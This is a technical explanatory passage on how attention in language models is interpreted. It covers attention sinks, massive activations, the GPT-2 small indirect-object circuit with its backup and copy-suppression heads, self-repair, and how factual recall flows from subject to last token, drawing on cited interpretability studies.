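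In BERT, common words also tend to have shorter transformed vectors, which reduces their effect. Word rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. An attention heatmap can therefore overstate the effect of common function words too.

The short vectors also explain the small gradients that Clark and colleagues found. With the other attention weights fixed, the gradient with respect to one weight is the dot product of f(xⱼ) and the gradient at the head's output, so it shrinks as f(xⱼ) gets shorter.

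### First tokens in decoder models

Models that generate text do something similar with the first token. Vig and Belinkov found that it received 57% of attention in GPT-2 small. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after encountering them while trying to save memory. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and an obvious way to save memory in a long conversation is to keep only the most recent ones.

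They tried this with Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Stored tokens | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks in place of the first four tokens worked almost as well as the original words, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which makes a head distribute all of its attention even when no token matches its query. The first tokens are a convenient place for that attention because every later token can attend to them.

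In the worked example, if the sink, which has a weight of 0.8, is removed, softmax raises the noun's weight from 0.2 to 1, and the noun's contribution rises from 0.8 to 4. So a sink that adds almost nothing to the output can still have a large effect on it by reducing the weight on other tokens.

### An off switch for heads

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small Llama-style models to see when attention sinks arise. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step training run, then grew stronger. In the fully trained Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens.

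In that model, the first token's key and value vectors are both short, but the key points in much the same direction as other tokens' queries, so the dot products are high. To test whether a sink needs any content, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, while 73% of heads had one on the extra key. The model's loss barely changed. When they fixed the extra value at a large vector, which would have added something unwanted to the output, the sink moved back to the first token.

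Researchers replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately, so the scores need not sum to 1. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 45% to about 2%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax and added a gate that multiplies each number in a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. In 15-billion-parameter models, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. In a version whose gate could not go below 0.5, the first token's share was still 45.1%. This is strong evidence that sinks work as an off switch for heads, because they nearly disappeared only when the gate could turn a head's output off.

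Other built-in alternatives have been less thorough at removing first-token sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which each head had its own learned sink, but the first token remained a sink in several heads. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) also reports first-token sinks in OpenAI's GPT OSS models, which have a similar feature. An attention map from a model with a built-in sink may therefore still need to be checked for first-token sinks.

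### A brake on mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of the switch in a first-layer head of Google's Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the text. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

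They also suggest why switching off so many heads could help a model. Each head blends vectors from different positions, and after many layers the vectors can become too alike to be useful. They derive an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. They multiply the attention weights along each path through the layers from the changed token to the other, add up the results, and scale the total by a constant that grows with depth. Attention to a sink reduces the weights on most of these paths.

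Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed. Without the beginning-of-sequence token, the change spread much further. Some of this effect may reflect general damage to the model's performance, because removing the token also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input. In small models they trained with a fixed starting token, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

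Their training experiments avoid this problem. Models trained on 128-token contexts developed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer contexts developed many more, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight of at least 0.8 on the first token rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion. But Gu and colleagues, who used a lower threshold of 0.3, saw a clear trend with size in only one of the five families they compared. The evidence on context length is therefore more convincing than the evidence on size.

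### Sinks and massive activations by depth

Sinks are rarest in the first layers and take most of the attention in many middle layers. The table lists some measured shares, including one from *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Depth | Attention to sink tokens | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Layers 6–10 of 12 | Over 50%, on separators | Clark and colleagues |
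| Llama 3.2 1B | Block 2 | 89%, on the first token | *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* |
| Ungated test model | Average of all layers | 46.7%, on the first token | Qiu and colleagues |
| Ungated test model | Layer 21 | 83%, on the first token | Qiu and colleagues |

Llama 2 7B shows the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues found that its first two layers attend mostly to recent tokens and that every later layer attends heavily to the first token.

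Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues link the change to massive activations, a few numbers in a token's vector that grow to thousands of times the usual size. They divide a model's depth into three phases. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention spreads widely. A massive activation then appears on the first token, and sinks dominate until about 85% of the way through. In the last layers, many heads attend sharply to nearby positions, such as the token itself or the one before it. The boundaries vary, and in some models the first phase lasts only one layer.

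They also report that the vectors at different positions become compressed in the middle layers, meaning that together they vary along fewer directions. They prove that if the squared length of the first token's vector is c times the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length lies along a single direction. With 100 tokens, and the first vector 1,000 times as long as each of the others, c is about 10,100 and the share is at least 99.99%. This would be true however much the other 99 vectors differed from one another, so the measured compression is weak evidence that the content tokens have become more alike.

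Researchers disagree somewhat about whether massive activations cause sinks. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's output at the first token of Llama 3 8B, the massive activation did not form, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* reports a smaller effect in Llama 3.2 1B. Changing one number in the first token's vector eliminated the massive activations, but the first token still received 46% of the attention in the next block, down from 89%.

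Models can also learn sinks without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) suppressed the massive activations by changing how the model normalises its vectors, and the sinks remained. Normalisation rescales a vector before each attention step. If a few huge numbers dominate the vector, it comes out almost the same every time, so heads have a consistent key to match. They conclude that common model designs make it easy to build sinks this way, but that either phenomenon can occur without the other.

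According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the attention sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

### What low entropy can mean

In the models Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, average attention entropy dropped abruptly after the first few layers, from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 on their scale. The drop coincided with the appearance of attention sinks, though a search that narrowed across layers would produce the same pattern. They note that entropy cannot distinguish a head that attends to a sink from one that attends to the current or previous token. Low entropy in a late layer could mean any of these, or that the head attends to the answer.

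The invented example below shows how much the measures can differ. The prompt has 100 tokens. The first token and the answer receive some of the attention, and the other 98 tokens share the rest. The first token's transformed vector has length 0.1, and all the others have length 1.

| Measure | Layer 5 | Layer 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the first token | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Weight on the answer | 0.10 | 0.05 |
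| Weight on the other 98 tokens together | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 4.01 | 0.62 |
| Answer's share after removing the first token and renormalising | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Answer's value-weighted contribution | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Answer's share of all value-weighted contributions | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Entropy falls steeply between the two layers, even though attention to the answer halves. Entropy alone could therefore make it look as if the model had narrowed its attention. Claims of narrowing, including those for long documents, need a separate measure of attention to the relevant text.

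Comparing prompts has a similar problem. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks in the middle and last layers are stronger on some prompts than on others. So if entropy is lower when a model answers correctly, the model may have focused better on the evidence, or more of its heads may have been inactive.

### Correcting for sinks

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, notes that many studies deal with sinks by excluding special tokens. This works well for finding which word a head prefers. Clark and colleagues ignored the separator and classification tokens when they tested heads for grammatical relations, and found that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads.

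Leaving out the sink works less well for measuring how much a head does. If the remaining weights are left as they are, attention to the answer can fall just because the sink has grown. The weights also no longer sum to 1, so their entropy is hard to interpret. Renormalising fixes the sum but can make a head that is almost switched off look focused on the answer. In the table, it raises the answer's share from 0.13 to 0.50, even though the answer's actual weight has fallen. Renormalised weights also describe a head that the model never ran, and actually running a model without its sinks can severely degrade it, as in Xiao and colleagues' test, where perplexity was 5,158.

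One also has to know which tokens are sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies sinks in some models that have different properties from the one on the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose looking for columns of the attention map that receive attention from most positions. This doesn't require choosing the tokens in advance, but it could also pick out a word that many later tokens need.

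Excluding a sink can also discard information if the sink is further into the input, where it can hold information copied from earlier tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026), which is about models that process images and text, cites an analysis arguing that the sink in these models encodes global information that shapes the output. Excluding a fixed first token in a decoder loses nothing specific to the prompt, because that token can attend only to itself and so has the same vector every time. A fixed system prompt at the start, which acts as a sink in some work on table questions, also has the same vectors for every input.

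Value weighting avoids having to choose the tokens and reduces the apparent importance of most sinks. But it measures only length, so it does not show when two equally long contributions cancel because they point in opposite directions, or whether any later component uses a long contribution. Contributions from different depths are also not directly comparable. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the vectors of ordinary tokens start to lengthen around the middle of the network, so a contribution of a given size changes them less in a late layer than in an early one. Value weighting also does not capture the sink's effect on the other attention weights.

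An attention knockout does capture that effect, so the choice of which token to block matters. At layer 20 in the table, blocking the answer raises the first token's weight from 0.90 to 0.95 and leaves the other 98 tokens with about 0.05 between them. The head loses the answer and little else changes. Blocking the first token instead raises the answer's weight and the combined weight of the other tokens from 0.05 to 0.50 each, so the value-weighted contributions add up to 1.00 instead of 0.19, about five times as much. If the model then fails, the cause may be all this extra information, even if the first token held none that the model needed.

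## Choosing a name: how attention in GPT-2 small settles on the right person

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In its late layers, several heads at the last token attend strongly to "Mary". Unlike attention to separators and first tokens, some of this attention produces the answer. Some of it makes the answer less likely, and an attention map does not show the difference. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the computation through 26 attention heads. Their circuit, meaning the set of components that carry out the task and the connections between them, has become a standard test case for methods of tracing a model's computation.

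### The task

The sentence names two people and then names one of them again as the giver, so the other should be the recipient (the indirect object). A simple procedure finds the recipient by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues built prompts from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is a token's score before the final softmax turns scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name scored higher in 99.3% of prompts.

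### Path patching

Activation patching can show that a head affects the answer, but the effect may be direct or may run through any number of later heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these routes. It needs a second prompt with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to", where no name repeats. To test whether head A directly affects a later head B, they did the following:

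1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give A its output from the three-name prompt and hold all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record the query, key or value that B would compute under these conditions.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only that query, key or value in B, and let everything after B respond.

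If the logit difference falls, the answer depends on something B gets from A. When B is the model's final output, the test measures A's direct effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues first found the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and continued back to the early layers.

The table lists the findings roughly in order of depth. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

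| Class | Heads | Position where it acts | Position it attends to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last "to" | Second "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last "to" | "Mary" |
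| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Last "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last "to" | Varies |

These seven classes use only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

### Detecting the repeated name

The model detects the repetition at the second "John" in two ways. First, three duplicate token heads attend directly back to the first "John". Two of them also attend strongly to earlier copies of a token in random text, so this behaviour is not specific to names. Second, a previous token head copies information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". An induction head then attends from the second "John" to "went", because induction heads attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token.

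The induction head connects "John" with "went", and path patching showed that this connection depends on what the previous token heads had written at "went". From the attention map alone, a reader could easily conclude that the head links subjects to their verbs. Path patching also identified head 5.8, which few people would notice on a map because it gives most of its attention to the start token and less than 0.1 to "went".

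The duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with output from prompts where the position information was different. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads, the next stage of the circuit. When they changed the name but kept its position, it fell by less than 8% of that drop.

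All of this happens at the second "John". Many studies plot only the attention from the last token across layers, which would not show any of it.

### Excluding the wrong name

The four S-inhibition heads carry the information to the last position. They give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51, which on an attention map looks like a step toward the wrong answer. Path patching showed that these heads influence the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Attention to "John" in layers 7 and 8 therefore helps the model predict "Mary".

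The S-inhibition heads send two signals about what to avoid: the name "John" and the position of the first "John". To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts with one or both signals altered. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
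| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these values to within about 7% of the original difference, on average:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for the three name signals in the order of the table. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the name movers attend to "John" and copy that instead.

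### Copying the right name

The three name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. The more a name mover attends to a name, the more its output raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This correlation doesn't establish whether the heads copy names in general, so Wang and colleagues also tested the heads' OV circuits. They took the vectors at many name positions, passed each through a head's OV circuit as if the head had attended only to that position, and converted the results to logits. For each name mover, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

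A plot of attention from the last token would show it attending to "John" in layers 7 and 8 and to "Mary" in layers 9 and 10. The interventions suggest that the earlier heads mark a name for exclusion and the later ones copy whichever name is left. Without the interventions, the plot could be mistaken for a search that starts with the wrong person and then corrects itself.

The two accounts make different predictions. If the model excludes repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should lead it to make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of prompts. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

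### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit in three ways. In each test, they switched off heads by replacing the heads' outputs with averages over three-name prompts built from the same template.

Faithfulness measures whether the circuit alone performs as well as the full model. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the performance. But a simpler circuit, with no negative or backup heads and fewer early heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit is therefore better, even though it leaves out heads with large effects on the output.

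Completeness compares the circuit C with the full model M after the same heads K are removed from both:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. If the model has a second route to the answer that the circuit lacks, removing the first route will ruin the circuit but not the model. The scores were small when K was a random set or one whole class. When Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets, however, they found scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them.

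Minimality requires every head to matter in at least some situation. For each head, there is a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing that head too changes the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. For some heads, the change is only slightly larger than 1%.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. The model could still do the task when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together.

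### Heads that attend to the right name and lower its probability

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" much as the name movers do, but patching their direct path to the output increased the logit difference. Their OV circuits lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. If we counted every head that attends to the right answer as supporting it, we would wrongly include these two.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what head 10.7 does in ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will repeat. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" because the model is predicting it, then lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

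They checked both halves of the mechanism in the head's weights. In an idealised test of the QK circuit, a query built from the prediction of a token matched that token best for 95.7% of the vocabulary. In the OV circuit, 84.7% of tokens were among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared how much this changed the model's output on web text with the change from removing the head's whole direct effect. By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does.

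In the Mary and John sentence, earlier name movers have already raised the score for "Mary" when head 10.7 attends to it. The head attends to "Mary" because the model is already predicting it, so high attention to the answer in a late layer can be a result of the prediction. Head 10.7 suppresses "Mary", but usually too weakly to change the model's first choice.

McDougall and colleagues are less sure why training produces such a head. The head may stop the model from copying too readily or being too confident. Removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident on average, though they note this could be incidental.

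*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a method that can distinguish the two kinds of head from their weights alone, without a prompt. It classified all three name movers as copying names and both negative heads as suppressing them.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports nearly the opposite case in GPT-2 Medium. One negative head seems to demote the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, so its attention to that name helps the model choose the right one.

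### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers to check for any they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other late heads compensated for much of the loss. The researchers called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers".

Backup heads are hard to recognise from the intact model's attention maps. Four of the eight already attended to names much as the name movers do, two split their attention between the right name and the first mention of the wrong one, and the other two favoured the wrong name.

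McDougall and colleagues worked out from the weights that backup heads attend less to a name when a name mover has copied it, while negative heads attend more. Removing the name movers therefore leads the backup heads to attend to "Mary" more and copy it more, while the negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less. Both changes help compensate for the missing name movers, and the negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

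Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the change on their own prompts. When they removed the name movers, the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. So removing the name movers would have reduced the logit difference about three times as much if the backup heads had not responded.

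To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablated each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and looked for heads whose effect grew. This method had an AUC of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance that a known backup head ranks above another head. The best method they tried that used only the intact model had an AUC of 0.67.

### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors having backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers while the model recalled facts. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally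 lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. For the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text, in several model families. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

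self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many late heads showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes removing a head improved the prediction.

Some of this compensation needs no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it is scaled up. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and the scaling factor rises by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat that figure as a rough guide. Rescaling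 probably accounts for less of the compensation in the name circuit, since the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance when Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed.

Rushing and Nanda found that, on more varied text, backup heads sometimes move names even in the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many such components do not switch on at all. Instead of only deleting a signal, they varied its strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the information that separates the two possible answers, and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

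E(λ) = own + γλ

With invented values of own = 0.2 and γ = −0.3, the component lowers the right answer by 0.1 in a normal run and raises it by 0.2 when the signal is removed. It follows the same rule in both cases, although an ablation would make it look like a backup that had just switched on. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted such a line, and γ was negative for all seven.

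Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but their results also show that the backups' response grew gradually as they removed more name movers. The trigger for this response is less clear. McDougall and colleagues found that the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary" had little influence on most backup heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that in a different model, Pythia-410M, cutting only the direct input from ablated heads to their backups did not reproduce the backup response.

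Rushing and Nanda consider incomplete repair manageable when finding circuits. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so most of them will stand out even if an ablation understates their effects. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly left out or included.

### The same task in newer traces and larger models

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and averaged over many prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying which earlier outputs a head's attention depends on. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups, depending on which person the sentence names first.

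Head 9.9 copies the right name in both groups but uses different signals to find it. When the giver comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the recipient comes first, as in the Mary and John sentence, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Its attention to the right name could look the same on both maps. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so Franco and colleagues regard the descriptions as suggestive.

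The grouping differs between models. In Pythia-160M, circuits varied more with the wording of the template than with the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The same components worked in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some signals between them were specific to one language.

Name order can matter in a larger model too, depending on how researchers look for the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With one discovery method, a circuit found on prompts that name the recipient first scored 0.87 on prompts with that order and 0.54 on prompts with the other order. With a related method, the scores were 0.96 and 0.86. Some of the apparent difference between mechanisms may therefore come from the discovery method.

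*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six models (three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5). In each, a limited set of directions in the residual stream at the last position controls the choice of name, and reversing the signal there reverses the answer. The paper also reports how well the model still separated the right name from the wrong one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) after such directions were removed at the repeated name, the last position, or both.

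| Directions removed at | GPT-2 small | The other five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The repeated name | 0.52 | 0.76–0.88 |
| The last position | 0.83 | 0.72–0.97 |
| Both | Not needed | At most 0.55 |

In GPT-2 small, removing the directions at the repeated name brought the model close to chance, which fits a circuit that detects the repetition there. The other models often still chose correctly after losing the directions at either position alone. Removing more directions at a single position brought some of them close to chance, but not GPT-2 Large or Llama 3.1.

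## Recalling a fact: what the last token takes from the subject, and at which layer

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" does not contain its answer, unlike the Mary and John sentence, where a head can copy the answer from the prompt. The model has to produce "Apple" from its parameters, so no attention map of this prompt can show attention to the answer. A map can show only that the last token, "by", attends to "Beats Music" at some layer. Researchers used interventions to find out at which layers that attention matters and what information it carries.

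### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the places where a model holds information about a subject. For the Beats Music prompt, it would work as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save the vector at every position and layer.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Beats Music" and run the model again. It can no longer tell which company the prompt is about, so the probability of "Apple" falls.
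3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved vector at one position and layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Vectors at the last token of the prompt also had large effects in the final layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there.

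At the subject's last token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the prompt's last token.

Later work casts some doubt on how precisely this method locates a fact. Geva and colleagues cite a study in which editing weights outside the places such methods identify changed a model's facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for minimal sets of layers that still let a model recall a fact. A fact can have more than one such set, and the layers in a set need not be adjacent.

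### Blocking attention to the subject

Causal tracing finds where information is, but a restored vector can affect any later layer, so the method doesn't show when the information moves. Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when it does. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. They blocked attention from the last token in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

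Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this drop was largest in earlier layers. The relation had its effect first even in prompts that name the subject first, so the sequence doesn't simply follow word order.

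The plot looks like a depth profile, but its vertical axis shows the damage from blocking a connection, not the size of the attention weight. A connection with a small weight could therefore score high, and one with a large weight could score zero.

Some of the damage measured in the knockout comes from removing the attention sink, though. Blocking the first position usually harms the prediction whatever token is there, and many prompts, including this one, start with the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 caused a drop of about 20% with the first position blocked and less than 5% with it open. The peaks remained, so the two-stage order holds.

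The drops also depend on the width of the window. With a window of one layer, blocking the relation in GPT-2 XL made no significant difference, perhaps because the relation's information moves over the course of several layers. Wider windows caused larger drops, which makes it hard to compare drops between models.

Geva and colleagues then blocked attention to all but one of the subject's tokens. GPT-2 XL usually kept its prediction if the last subject token was left unblocked. When that token was blocked, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. In the example, the prediction at "by" therefore depends on attention to the position of "Music" and much less on attention to "Beats".

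### Three steps from "Beats Music" to "Apple"

The vector at "Music" can represent the whole name because the early layers have added information about the subject to it. To see what a subject's vector contained, Geva and colleagues converted it into token scores as if it came from the final layer, a method called the logit lens. They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

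The average share of related tokens approached 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the mean of the subject's original embeddings. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLPs at this position reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention there reduced it by less than 30%. The MLPs therefore produce most of this enrichment, which is consistent with Meng and colleagues' account.

While the subject's vector is still gaining information, the last token takes in the relation. It then attends to the subject and extracts the one attribute that matches the relation. In 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the last token had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the figure for attention layers to 30.2%.

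In these cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when Geva and colleagues converted the subject's own vector into token scores, so the heads do more than pass along an answer that was already prominent. In 30.2% of these cases, they found a head whose OV circuit maps one of the subject's tokens to the answer. For example, one head in layer 37 maps "iPod" to "Apple". Some factual knowledge therefore seems to be stored in the attention heads, whereas Meng and colleagues had located it in the MLPs.

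Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer, extraction fell by up to half.

### The same steps in other models

The late transfer from the subject also occurs in models without standard attention. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts the knockout to Mamba, a family of models that carry information forward in a running state. Blocking the flow from the subject to the last token in the late-middle layers again markedly impairs recall. *Beyond Importance* (2026) swaps the outputs of components between prompts in GPT-2 small and finds a compatible order. The first MLP is sensitive mainly to the relation, and attention in layer 9 mainly to the subject.

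Enrichment may vary more between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models. When they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject's last token, early MLPs had the largest effect in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B. In most Qwen models, early attention also mattered a lot.

A second test gave a different result. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector but kept selected layers in their noisy state. Keeping the attention layers with the most concentrated effects noisy removed only 8% of the benefit of restoration, compared with 84% for the MLPs. They suggest that information can get around a blocked attention layer by another path. One of the smaller Llama models also behaved like Qwen in the first test, so it is still unclear how far the difference depends on model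 family.

The flow from the subject to the last token can be strong even when the answer is false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures the subject's value-weighted contribution to the last token in Llama 3 8B. In the middle layers, this contribution was large both for true answers and for false answers that the model derived from associations with the subject. It was smaller for false answers that had little to do with the subject. This counts against an earlier proposal to detect false answers by their weak attention to the subject.

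### Attention to a position is not attention to a word

A heatmap for the Beats Music prompt might show "by" attending to "Music" in the upper layers. By those layers, the "Music" position also holds the other half of the company's name and a good deal of information about the company, so it would be mostly wrong to conclude that the model is using the word "music". A more extreme case is the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended to "a" because an earlier head had stored a country there.

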